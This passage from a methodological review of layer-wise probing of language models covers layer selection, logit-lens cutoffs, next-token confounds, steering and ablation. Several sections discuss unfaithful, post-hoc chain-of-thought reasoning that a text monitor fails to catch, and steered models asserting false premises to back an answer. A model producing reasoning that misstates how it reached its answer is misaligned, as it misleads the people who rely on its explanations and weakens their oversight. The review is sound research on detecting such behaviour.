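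Using the formula for $\mathrm{SE}_0$ would have given a different answer. With 26 texts in the smaller class, $\mathrm{SE}_0$ is at most 0.081, however large the other class is. A score of 0.759 is then at least 3.2 standard errors above chance, and multiplying the single-layer p-value by 32 gives about 0.02 at most. But the formula assumes a fixed probe and independent test examples. Cross-validation on a few dozen texts satisfies neither condition, because each text helps to train the probes that score the others. The conservative projection may explain the rest of the difference. The result does not show that Llama lacks the signal, since 26 texts may be too few to detect it, but the position of the best layer is not evidence about depth.

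A significant result would support the claim that the property is decodable from at least one layer, but not that the signal appears late. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations at every layer, so a signal equally strong at all 32 layers would also lead to its rejection.

### Nested selection and the bootstrap

Nested layer selection scores the best layer without the inflation caused by searching for it. The researcher holds out one fold of the data, chooses a layer by cross-validation within the remaining folds, trains a probe there, and scores it on the held-out fold. The researcher repeats this for every fold, and the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. Angdembay and colleagues chose the layer this way for Llama's probe on wrong answers.

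Diera and Scherp trained probes on Llama 3.1 with word pairs in three sentence templates, then tested them on an unfamiliar template. Accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while peak accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92. They conclude that the relation signals are mostly unaffected by phrasing. However, the peak is the highest accuracy any layer reached on the test data, so a researcher using the probes on a new template would not know in advance which layer to read.

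Nested selection also gives one chosen layer per fold. If five folds choose layers 9, 12, 17, 29 and 30, the data do not determine a depth. If all five choose layer 29, that is some evidence for that depth, but weaker evidence than five independent choices would be, because the folds share most of their training texts.

A bootstrap over questions measures the uncertainty in the peak's location more directly:

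1. Score every text at every layer, using probes that were not trained on any text about the same question.
2. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and include all the texts for each question every time it is drawn.
3. Recompute the layer curve from the stored scores and record its peak.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the peaks.

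Resampling texts instead of questions would make the range too narrow, because answers to the same question share its wording and difficulty. Diera and Scherp used each word pair in three sentences. If their bootstrap resampled sentences instead of pairs, their intervals for the peak, which are already wide, should be even wider. The same procedure would show how precisely the data determine Llama's peak layer under each kind of faithfulness label.

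Resampling questions with replacement while keeping the probes fixed ignores how the probes would change with different training data. Retraining the probes on each resample would fix this, but the researcher would have to split the questions into training and test sets before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same question could end up in both sets.

The peak of a flat curve can jump between distant layers, so it also helps to bootstrap a direct measure of lateness. One option is the average score over the last third of the layers minus the average over the middle third, with both ranges fixed in advance. This difference is 0.001 for the invented curve that peaks at layer 28 and about 0.26 for the curve that rises at layer 25. A bootstrap interval well above zero is evidence for late emergence, provided the early layers score lower than the late ones.

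Broad ranges of layers are also less sensitive to preprocessing than exact layers. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes on 215 prompts from 16 categories, in four models, and compared the order in which the categories became decodable. The order changed substantially when he replaced the default preprocessing, which standardized the activations. Its rank correlation with the default order was 0.287 when he used raw activations and 0.101 when he rescaled each activation to the same length. Bouwens therefore reports only early, middle and late phases.

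### Concept depth and Bloom's taxonomy

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models usually acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained probes at each layer of nine models on nine datasets covering facts, emotions and reasoning. They summarize how probe accuracy changes across layers with a "jumping point", the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the previous layer, and a "converging point", where accuracy stops changing much.

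Because the jumping point is defined by a ratio, it depends on where the curve starts. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as a jump, but a rise from 0.80 to 0.87 does not, and a curve that climbs from 0.50 by 0.04 per layer never jumps. As printed, the definition of the converging point picks the deepest layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which is the last layer of any curve that ends flat. Jin and colleagues evidently mean the start of the plateau, since they report early converging points. Even with that reading, an early converging point can mean that the probe succeeded early or that it never improved. They note that the converging point comes early when accuracy changes little.

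Their evidence for the link with complexity is partly circular. They call a dataset easy if probes classify it well at an early or middle depth, and complex if probes need deeper layers or fail. They also measured difficulty by asking three models the questions directly, and report that the two measures agree. But they class CommonClaim, a dataset of factual claims, as easy because its probe curve levels off early, although it had the second-lowest accuracy by direct questioning (0.649). They class Counterfact as complex, although the models did better on it (0.713). On the two reasoning datasets, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The curves show that datasets become decodable at different depths, but not that complexity explains the difference or that the hardest concepts appear in late layers.

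*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports an early signal and shows why an accuracy curve needs a baseline from the text alone. Raimondi and Gabbrielli probed four models for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an education scheme that sorts questions by the thinking they require, from remembering to creating. The dataset had 188 questions per level, so chance accuracy was 16.7%, and probes at the first layers already scored well above that. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 73%, probably because questions at each level tend to use typical verbs such as "define" or "design".

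Raimondi and Gabbrielli define the onset as the first layer where accuracy reaches 90%. This is layer 2 for Qwen, layer 4 for Llama and for a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama, and layer 11 for Gemma. A threshold just above chance would have put the onset at the first layer in every model, where the words of the question may be enough to explain the accuracy. The 90% threshold is better because it is above the word-count baseline, but it is still arbitrary. Raimondi and Gabbrielli then use layer 5 as a reference point for all models and describe accuracy there as near its ceiling in all of them, although Gemma doesn't reach 90% until layer 11.

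After the onset, accuracy stayed flat while the distances between the class means kept growing. The paper interprets this as progressive separation of the levels, but it uses plain Euclidean distance, so an increase in the size of the activations could explain the growth on its own, as it could in CLUE.

### A plateau may hide a change

Probes for the truth of a statement give another flat accuracy curve. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3-8B to distinguish true statements from false ones, such as claims about which language someone speaks. Accuracy was above 95% at all middle and late layers and peaked at layer 11. The peak was a reasonable place to intervene, but it is weak evidence of where the signal arises, because probes on later layers were nearly as accurate.

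"Emergence" in the paper's title mainly means emergence during training. A small transformer trained on invented facts memorized them within about 1,000 batches but began to encode truth linearly only after about 7,500. One experiment also bears on depth. In four of five runs of a three-layer model, the first layer formed the truth signal at the token that completed a statement, and the second layer copied it to the next token. In those runs, a probe on the next token alone would detect the signal one layer after it first formed.

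Cross-layer transfer can test whether a plateau reflects a single signal. The researcher trains a probe at one layer and scores it, unchanged, on the activations from every other layer. If the layer-10 probe from the invented curve also reached about 0.90 at layer 28, the later layers would have preserved a direction that was already there. If it failed, a different signal might have replaced the early one, so a signal could have emerged late even though the curve was flat.

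Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, used this test to study how eight models represent jealousy and the factors that cause it, such as another person's superiority. They gave the models pairs of short scenarios that differed in one factor, and took the average difference between the paired activations as the factor's direction. They checked whether the scenario with more of the factor scored higher along that direction in new pairs. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, with occasional high peaks, and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers. Directions from the early peaks did poorly in later layers. Shou and Guan suggest that these early directions reflected surface features, such as sentence length, and that stable representations form only later.

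That is plausible, but the probe may also fail to transfer because the model keeps the same information and writes it in a different direction. Henry, for example, found little similarity between the directions at a single concept's shallow and deep peaks. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could test the early probe at its own layer on pairs matched for length and wording. If it still works, the early signal is more than a surface feature. Shou and Guan don't report such a test or give figures for the transfer, so their evidence supports a change between early and late layers but doesn't show what changed. The scoring method also makes the late layers look better, since comparing two matched scenarios is easier than classifying one alone.

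### Cutoffs and apparent abruptness

Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, makes a stronger claim than any of these, that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the final layers. Gao uses the logit lens, which requires no trained probe. It applies the model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at every layer and ranks every vocabulary token by its score. Gao counts a fact as emerging at the first layer where the correct answer's first token ranks in the top ten. If that never happens at an intermediate layer, Gao records the final layer.

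In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this put 702 of 817 questions (85.9%) at the final layer. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Gao calls the phenomenon Late Crystallization.

The rule for missing answers is a serious problem because it treats an answer that never appears the same as one that appears at layer 28. Qwen ranked the correct answer first among the listed options on only 22% of these questions, so it probably didn't know many of the answers. In Gao's control, a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B were scored as 100% late, and Gao excludes them from the comparison because they can't do the task without examples. A model that doesn't know the answer therefore looks like one in which the answer crystallizes last. These two models also had the highest rates of late answers on the factual questions, at 93.4% and 89.8%.

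The sentiment control gave 0.5% for Qwen and 2.0% for Mistral-7B, which suggests that the method does not classify every kind of prediction as late. But it gave 49.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.4% on facts. Gao takes the contrast as evidence that lateness is specific to factual recall. The contrast may instead arise because sentiment has a small set of likely answer words, which can easily enter the top ten, while a factual answer competes with thousands of other names and nouns.

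To test whether the logit lens was at fault, Gao used the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to each layer before reading off the vocabulary. The share of late answers was almost the same, at 85.7%, but the average layer of emergence fell from 27.3 to 25.1. If both methods record the final layer for answers missing from the earlier layers, the remaining answers appeared at about layer 23 on average with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens.

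Mistral is better evidence of lateness, because only 27.1% of its answers were scored at the final layer. By the same arithmetic, the rest entered the top ten at about layer 24 of 32 on average, in the last third. This supports the claim that correct answers tend to appear late in the vocabulary predictions. It doesn't show that the knowledge is absent earlier, because a layer can hold information in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode.

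The apparent abruptness is a separate question, and a cutoff can create it from steady progress. Suppose the rank of the correct token halves at every layer, from 16,384th at layer 14 to first at layer 28. Nothing sudden happens, but the measure records "absent" up to one layer and "present" from the next, and the cutoff decides which layer that is:

| Cutoff | First layer where the answer appears |
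|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 19 |
| Top 100 | 22 |
| Top 10 | 25 |
| Top 1 | 28 |

Gao varied the cutoff in Qwen and found that 100% of answers first reached the top one at the final layer, compared with 85.9% for the top ten and 64.7% for the top hundred. Gao considers the result robust because most answers still appeared late at the loosest cutoff. But about a third had already reached the top hundred at an intermediate layer, and more might have counted as early with a cutoff of a thousand. To show a real jump, a researcher would plot the median log-rank or log-probability of the answer at each layer, with a separate plot for questions the model ultimately answers correctly. A gradual process would give a sloping line, while crystallization would give a flat line with a sudden drop in rank at the end.

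AUROC can also have the opposite effect and make a gradual change look early. Suppose the Mahalanobis distance between two Gaussian classes grows steadily from 0 to 5 over 32 layers. The best probe's AUROC is already about 0.92 at layer 13, so the remaining 19 layers can add only about 0.08 more. The curve seems to rise early and then stop, although the classes separate at the same rate throughout.

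## Signals that late layers carry for other reasons

Even when a probe's score rises in late layers by more than noise and a search over layers can explain, the probe may be reading, instead of the property, another signal that grows with depth and correlates with the labels. This is a particular risk in late layers because they prepare the model's next word, so signals that correlate with the upcoming text become readable there.

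### How the next word becomes readable

Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for two words $a$ and $b$. Leaving out the final rescaling step, the model's preference between them depends on the final vector $h_L$ as follows:

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_L$$

The difference between a model's logits for two words, $a$ and $b$, is a linear probe on the last layer with weights $u_a - u_b$ and no offset. A linear probe can therefore always read from the last layer which of the two words the model gives a higher probability, and it can predict any label that correlates with this. Suppose that, in a balanced set of texts, a model gives "So" a higher probability than "But" as the next word after 80% of the faithful texts and 30% of the unfaithful ones. A probe with these weights classifies 75% of the texts correctly, although it measures only which of the two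 words is more likely to come next.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, measured the depth at which models begin to form a prediction. They gave 144 calendar questions, such as "Four months from March is", to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They imitated a different question by shifting the activation at "March" towards the average for another starting month, and imposed a different answer by shifting the activation at the last token towards the average for questions where the model predicted another month. Editing the starting month had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the last token had the larger effect in the rest.

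Haim and McNamee also compared activations from different Wikipedia passages. For tokens that varied between passages, the angle between two activations tracked the difference between the model's next-token predictions only in the late phase. Late activations therefore partly reflect what the model will predict next.

The calendar experiment does not show that late layers do nothing else, because Haim and McNamee edited different tokens in the two conditions. By the late layers, attention has probably already copied the starting month to the last token, so an edit at "March" can no longer affect the output. They also acknowledge studying only one class of tasks.

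Classification tasks show more directly what late layers add, because the label is itself the next word. After "I like this movie. Sentiment:", the model should write "positive". Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, distinguish two properties of the last token's activations:

- Separability is the accuracy of a linear probe on new examples.
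- Alignment is the agreement between the direction that separates the classes and $u_a - u_b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two label words.

A model's accuracy at choosing between two labels provably cannot exceed that of the best linear classifier on its final activations. The classifier may separate examples along any direction, but the model must use $u_a - u_b$, the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors. The model matches the best classifier when that classifier's direction is $u_a - u_b$ and no other word outscores the two labels.

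In Llama 2 70B, with eight solved examples in the prompt, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low in those layers and rose sharply afterwards. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) replicated this pattern in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, using Llama-3-8B and three datasets covering movie reviews, news topics and question types. Probe accuracy peaked in the early-to-middle layers, while similarity to the label's row of the unembedding matrix rose sharply only in the final layers.

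In these tasks, the model has sorted the inputs by the middle of the network, and the later layers turn the result into a word. A method that relies on the output vocabulary will therefore place a concept later than a probe does. The logit lens is such a method, which may partly explain why Gao found factual answers in late layers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar order for three modes of sycophancy. Every separation metric peaked at layer 18 and then declined, and the activations affected the output most 4 to 8 layers later. But that effect was small, at most 0.063 on a scale where 1 is the whole effect, so this is weak evidence about timing.

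### Two probes at the same position

Imminent emission is the information in an activation about the words the model is about to write. It is a serious problem for probes that predict a model's answer during its reasoning. A model that compares several candidate answers names them in its text, and just before each name, the activation must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may instead be detecting the next name.

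*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separates the two signals with dual-target probing, which trains two probes of the same design at the same token, one for each signal. The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate answer appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature marks the right one. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Han and colleagues kept only texts that ended with the right answer. In each text, they found the first point where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At the token before that name, one probe predicted the next candidate, $M$, and the other predicted the final answer, $F$.

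The two probes have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract the average chance level from each accuracy and define the emission gap as

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

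The table gives their main results, with chance levels in brackets.

| Model and task | Texts | Next candidate | Final answer | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

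The final answer was not detectable in any of the three settings at the threshold Han and colleagues had set before the analysis. The result for Logical Deduction, a public benchmark, is less clean. Only 61 texts met the condition that the model had not yet named the right answer, so Han and colleagues used their planned fallback, which drops that condition.

Probes for the final answer succeeded only just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens afterwards, it had fallen to 0.389. A researcher who measured only at the end of the reasoning would report that the answer is highly decodable, but most of that score could come from the word about to appear.

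Layer 32 is the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where a strong signal about the next word is no surprise. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at four earlier layers:

| Layer | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate | 0.204 | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Final answer | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.196 | 0.204 | 0.221 |

Probe accuracy for the next candidate is at chance halfway through the network, jumps by layer 20 and stays near its maximum, a pattern that papers describe as emergence in depth. If the next candidate had been the right answer in most of these texts, a probe with a single target would have produced the same curve, which would have looked like a decision forming in the later layers. Han and colleagues ran the sweep on one model and one task, so the jump may occur at a different depth in others.

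### Planted signals

A score of 0.221 might only mean that the probe is too weak to find the final answer. To check this, Han and colleagues used a planted-signal control, which adds a known signal to the activations and tests whether the probe recovers it. They added the vector for the right candidate to each activation, at full strength and at two fractions of it, and trained the probe again. These are the accuracies for the final answer on DecisionDepth:

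| Model | No planted signal | 0.03 of full strength | 0.1 of full strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.221 | 0.249 | 0.317 | 0.975 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.867 |

The probe can detect a planted final-answer signal at a tenth of full strength, so any natural signal of the same kind that it missed would have to be weaker than that. But the control covers only the direction in which Han and colleagues planted the signal, and a model might encode its answer along a different one. On Logical Deduction, the probe recovered the planted signal at full strength but not at a tenth, so its failure to find the final answer there is less informative.

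Han and colleagues also tested larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, this time on activations from before the reasoning began. As the probes grew, they memorized more of the training data, and their accuracy on it rose from 0.300 to 0.959. Accuracy on new examples stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the chance level of 0.176.

### A counterexample and two failed checks

The token a model is about to emit does not always dominate its late layers. In a second comparison, Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They used probes that combined activations from the whole text so far through attention, and applied them at every position where the next option letter differed from the model's final answer. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628 at layer 22 and 0.576 at layer 31, while the next-letter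 probe beat its own baseline by 0.230 and 0.173.

The final-answer signal in this setting is hard to explain as the model being about to output a letter. It was 0.402 above baseline even before the text had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. The direction of the difference between the final-answer and next-letter results matters more than its size, because the next letter keeps changing throughout a text while the final answer stays the same, which makes the next letter harder to predict.

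The model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which change reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing each of two models on two tasks, but on DecisionDepth the next-candidate probes didn't train properly. Only 2 of the 12 probes for Qwen3.5-4B reduced their training loss, and for Qwen3-8B one probe at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with. They reported no accuracies for these cases and argue that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent. Their earlier result supports this argument, since a simpler probe had scored 0.966 at reading the next candidate from Qwen3.5-4B.

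Han and colleagues tried to test whether the model acts on these signals by steering the layer-20 activations in the direction that made the probe favour a different candidate. As a check, they applied the steering where the model writes its answer. This should have changed the answer, but it did so in none of 400 cases. They called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it.

In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same text. The model then wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. This fits with the next name and the final answer being separate signals. But they point out that the whole activation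 contains everything the model needs to write the next word, so replacing it is almost bound to change that word. They also had not decided in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as no effect.

They conclude that a probe's success in recovering an answer candidate is not, by itself, evidence that the model has made a decision. They do not conclude that the models lacked information about their final answers, that the next mention of a candidate causes the decision, or that the signal generally comes mainly from what the model is about to output. The conclusion is well supported, because a single clear case shows that the inference can fail. How often it fails is unknown. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the main analysis excluded texts with wrong answers.

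### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Other studies predict a model's final answer from its activations well before the model writes it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. The probe direction was the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, each at its best layer.

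| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The order of "yes" and "no" among the options was random, so the probes could not succeed by predicting an option letter. They seem to track the model's answer more than the right one. On the anachronism questions, the AUROC against Qwen 2.5 3B's own answers was 0.996. A probe that detected only the right answer would have had an AUROC of roughly 0.8, because the model answered 78.8% of those questions correctly.

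Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding multiples of the probe direction at every token after the prompt, and compared the result with random directions of the same length at right angles to it. The probe direction flipped the answer more often in every combination of model and task, usually by a wide margin. Random directions also flipped some answers, with the flip rate levelling off near 50%, as expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

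Some of the steered models produced false statements that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others produced correct premises followed by a conclusion that contradicted them. Cox and colleagues take these contradictions as evidence that the direction does not affect the answer only by changing the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that they also steered the tokens where the model writes its answer, so part of the effect may come from steering the answer word directly. Stopping the steering just before the final-answer phrase would separate these explanations, but they leave that test for future work.

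The direction may also partly represent words the model is about to write. When Cox and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring words for the anachronism task included general concepts such as "impossible". A model about to explain why a sentence is impossible might have such a direction active because of the words it will soon write. A second probe at the same token, trained to predict the opening words of the reasoning, would show how much of the signal comes from those upcoming words.

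The steering result does not extend to GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. Probes on this model did worse on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect even on that task.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

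- An attention probe combined the activations from all tokens so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and said which answer the model had settled on, if any.

On MMLU questions, the probes and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started low and improved together in DeepSeek-R1, while in GPT-OSS the gap between the monitor and the other two was smaller than on MMLU. The agreement between probes and forced answering matters because forced answering has no trained classifier that could pick up accidental features of its training data.

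Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by the interpretability company behind the study, reports that the best attention probes reached 87.98% accuracy on MMLU, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on a single token never exceeded 31.85%, where chance is 25%. This seems to conflict with the results of Cox and colleagues, but their probes always read the same token of a fixed prompt. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe for every position in a long text, and suggest that the answer is not consistently present at any one token.

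The final answer was decodable in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and in the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's, which also does not fit a strict claim that the signal emerges late.

These findings are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. When a model can recall the answer or judge it immediately, the answer can be present before the reasoning starts. DecisionDepth puzzles require working through steps, and the final answer could be decoded at the prompt no better than chance (0.178 against 0.180). Cox and colleagues got their weakest results on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most.

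The two studies also probed different positions. Han and colleagues chose tokens where a wrong candidate was about to appear, where a signal about the next word is strongest. Boppana and colleagues used lettered options, and models seldom write the letter of their answer before the conclusion. The next-word signal and the answer signal can also coexist in one activation along different directions, as they did in Qwen3-8B. An early answer signal is therefore credible when it appears at positions where the answer is not about to be written. At other positions, a researcher needs the second probe to tell the signals apart.

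### Rival signals for a faithfulness probe

The model's imminent output is one of several late-layer signals that could explain a published faithfulness result, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Each of these signals needs its own control.

| Rival signal | How it can pass for faithfulness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Human-labelled unfaithful texts more often have wrong answers | Train and test separately on right and wrong answers, or shuffle labels within each group |
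| Question difficulty | Flips come from questions the model failed, genuine solutions from ones it solved | Use the same questions in both classes, and require the probe to beat one that sees only the question |
| Trace length | Texts in one class run longer | Match the lengths, or shuffle labels among texts of similar length |
| Hint wording | The probe detects the hint or its effect on phrasing | Delete the hint before storing activations, and test on a kind of hint absent from training |
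| Format | The classes come from different prompts or templates | Use one template for both, and compare with a text-only baseline |
| Position | One label is more common at some token positions | Shuffle labels among activations at the same position |
| Imminent emission | The classes continue with different words | Train a second probe on the next words, and compare classes where the next word is the same |

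Correctness is particularly likely to produce a false late peak because, as Liang and colleagues argue, it may become easier for a probe to detect in later layers. A faithfulness probe that relied on correctness would show the same rise.

Question difficulty can confound a probe for unfaithful reasoning, and the direction of the effect depends on the labels. With human labels, unfaithful texts are concentrated on wrong answers, so they tend to come from harder questions. Under Boppana and colleagues' definition, unfaithful reasoning is most common on easy questions, where the model has its answer before it starts reasoning. A probe that detected only difficulty could score above chance on both kinds of label, with its sign reversed between them. Matching difficulty exactly would remove this shortcut, but it could also remove some of the real signal, because easiness may be one of the reasons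 a model rationalizes.

Format signals usually appear in layers too early for the model to have computed the concept being probed. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a probe on the first layers separated factual-recall prompts from reasoning prompts with an AUROC of about 0.99. The model can hardly have begun to reason by then, so the probe was probably responding to how the prompts were written. An unfaithfulness probe that succeeds at layer 1 is suspect for the same reason. Format signals can also persist into late layers, so a probe whose accuracy peaks late may still be detecting format.

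Dual-target probing needs adapting for faithfulness, because the model never writes "faithful" or "unfaithful" as its next word. The researcher can choose a fixed window, such as the next ten tokens, and record features of the text the model writes there, such as whether it states a conclusion, names the hinted option or starts to check its work. If a probe for those features explains the faithfulness score, the claim fails the control. Using the model's full next-token distribution instead would be too strict. The vocabulary has far more words than the residual stream has dimensions, so the scores of all words together usually determine the last layer's activation except for its length. Every signal in that layer would then count as information about the next word.

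A simpler check is to compare texts at positions where the next word is identical. For example, the researcher could store activations only at tokens followed by "Therefore" in both classes. This reduces the signal from upcoming words but doesn't remove it, because the classes may still differ in how much probability the model gave "Therefore" or in what it will write afterwards.

Researchers can also use planted signals to test whether every signal is easier to read in late layers. They add a signal with randomly assigned labels at each layer in turn, scaled to the same fraction of the typical activation length, and train a probe to recover it. Suppose the probe's AUROC for the planted signal rises from 0.70 at layer 10 to 0.85 at layer 28, and the AUROC for faithfulness rises by the same amount. The rise for faithfulness would then not be evidence of anything specific to that concept. Han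 and colleagues planted signals only at the last layer, so their results don't show whether this happens.

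## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can pass every control for rival signals and still read something that has no effect on the model's output. Three claims about a property at a given layer are easy to confuse:

- The property is readable if a linear probe at that layer predicts it.
- It is movable if changing the activations there, along a direction associated with the property, changes the model's behaviour.
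- The model relies on it if its normal computation, with nobody intervening, depends on the property at that layer.

A probe may read a property that the model doesn't use, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction may not change the answer. A model can also use information that no linear probe can read, such as the product of two coordinates. Even when a push does change the answer, the model may not normally use what was pushed. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two coordinates, and the second is always zero in normal runs. Pushing the second coordinate changes the answer, although that coordinate normally carries no information.

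### Steering

Steering tests whether a property is movable.

1. Choose a layer and a direction $v$, usually the difference between the class means or the probe's weights, and scale it to unit length.
2. Run the model on new prompts and replace the residual stream at that layer, $h$, with $h + \alpha v$. Later layers then compute from the changed vector.
3. Measure behaviour with something other than the probe, such as the share of answers that change.
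4. Repeat with several strengths $\alpha$, both positive and negative.

Adding a random vector of the same length as $v$ shows how much any change of that size affects the output. This control is lenient, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given direction (the typical cosine is about 0.016), and activations may hardly vary along it. A stricter control uses random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along $v$.

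The researcher also has to check that the intervention works. A null result from an intervention that is too weak, or from faulty code, looks the same as one from a signal the model ignores. Han and colleagues discarded their steering experiment because it failed this check. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) builds a similar check into its measurements. For each unit it tests, it records the typical size of the effect measured when there should be none, and it treats any smaller effect as unresolved rather than zero.

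Finally, a strong push can damage the text, and if the model can no longer write fluently, a changed answer is weak evidence about the property. Researchers can measure the damage by perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text), fluency ratings or accuracy on an unrelated task.

### Removing one direction

Directional ablation removes whatever lies along a unit direction $\hat w$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

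*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the change in a model's accuracy after ablating the direction a probe reads doesn't establish whether the model needs the property. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that it does, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the activation holds a label $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The model fails if later layers read the first coordinate, and its output is unchanged if they read the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read the label from the second coordinate.

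To test this on real networks, Jiang trained four-layer models on three tasks: the parity of a string of bits, the product of a sequence of permutations, and the nesting depth of brackets. Removing one direction left a refitted probe within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of 60 cases. The same removal lowered a transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, and lowered the models' accuracy on the other two tasks by between 0% and 4.9%. The information remained whether the drop was large or small, so the drops measure how fragile the model is to the loss of one direction.

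Refitting the probe takes little compute and catches the problem. Jiang describes two further faults that can invalidate an ablation:

- Researchers often standardize activations before training a probe. Converting the weights back can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary, so that removing it does almost nothing.
- The probe and the intervention may act on different vectors. Some software returns the last layer's activations after the final rescaling step, while an ablation changes them before it. These mismatches are largest at the two ends of the network, including the late layers that many claims are about.

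### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to remove a property more thoroughly:

1. Train a probe at one layer and project out its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Call the number of removed directions $k$.
4. Run the model with all $k$ directions removed at that layer, and measure its behaviour.
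5. Do the same with $k$ random directions, since removing many directions does damage whatever they encode.

According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the original study found that a property's probing score need not correlate with its importance for the task.

With this method, Jiang found that most of the models' above-chance accuracy depended on representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was removed. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy, $(\text{clean} - \text{ablated})/(\text{clean} - \text{chance})$, so a fall from 95% to 60% where chance is 50% counts as 0.78. On the parity and permutation tasks, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.04.

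One exception was a run on a copy of Mamba, an architecture that uses a running state instead of attention. Removing 23 directions left a new probe scoring 0.514, near the chance level of 0.5, but the model still solved the parity task. This result supports a claim that the model does not rely on the information the probe is trained to read, although that information may have survived in a nonlinear form.

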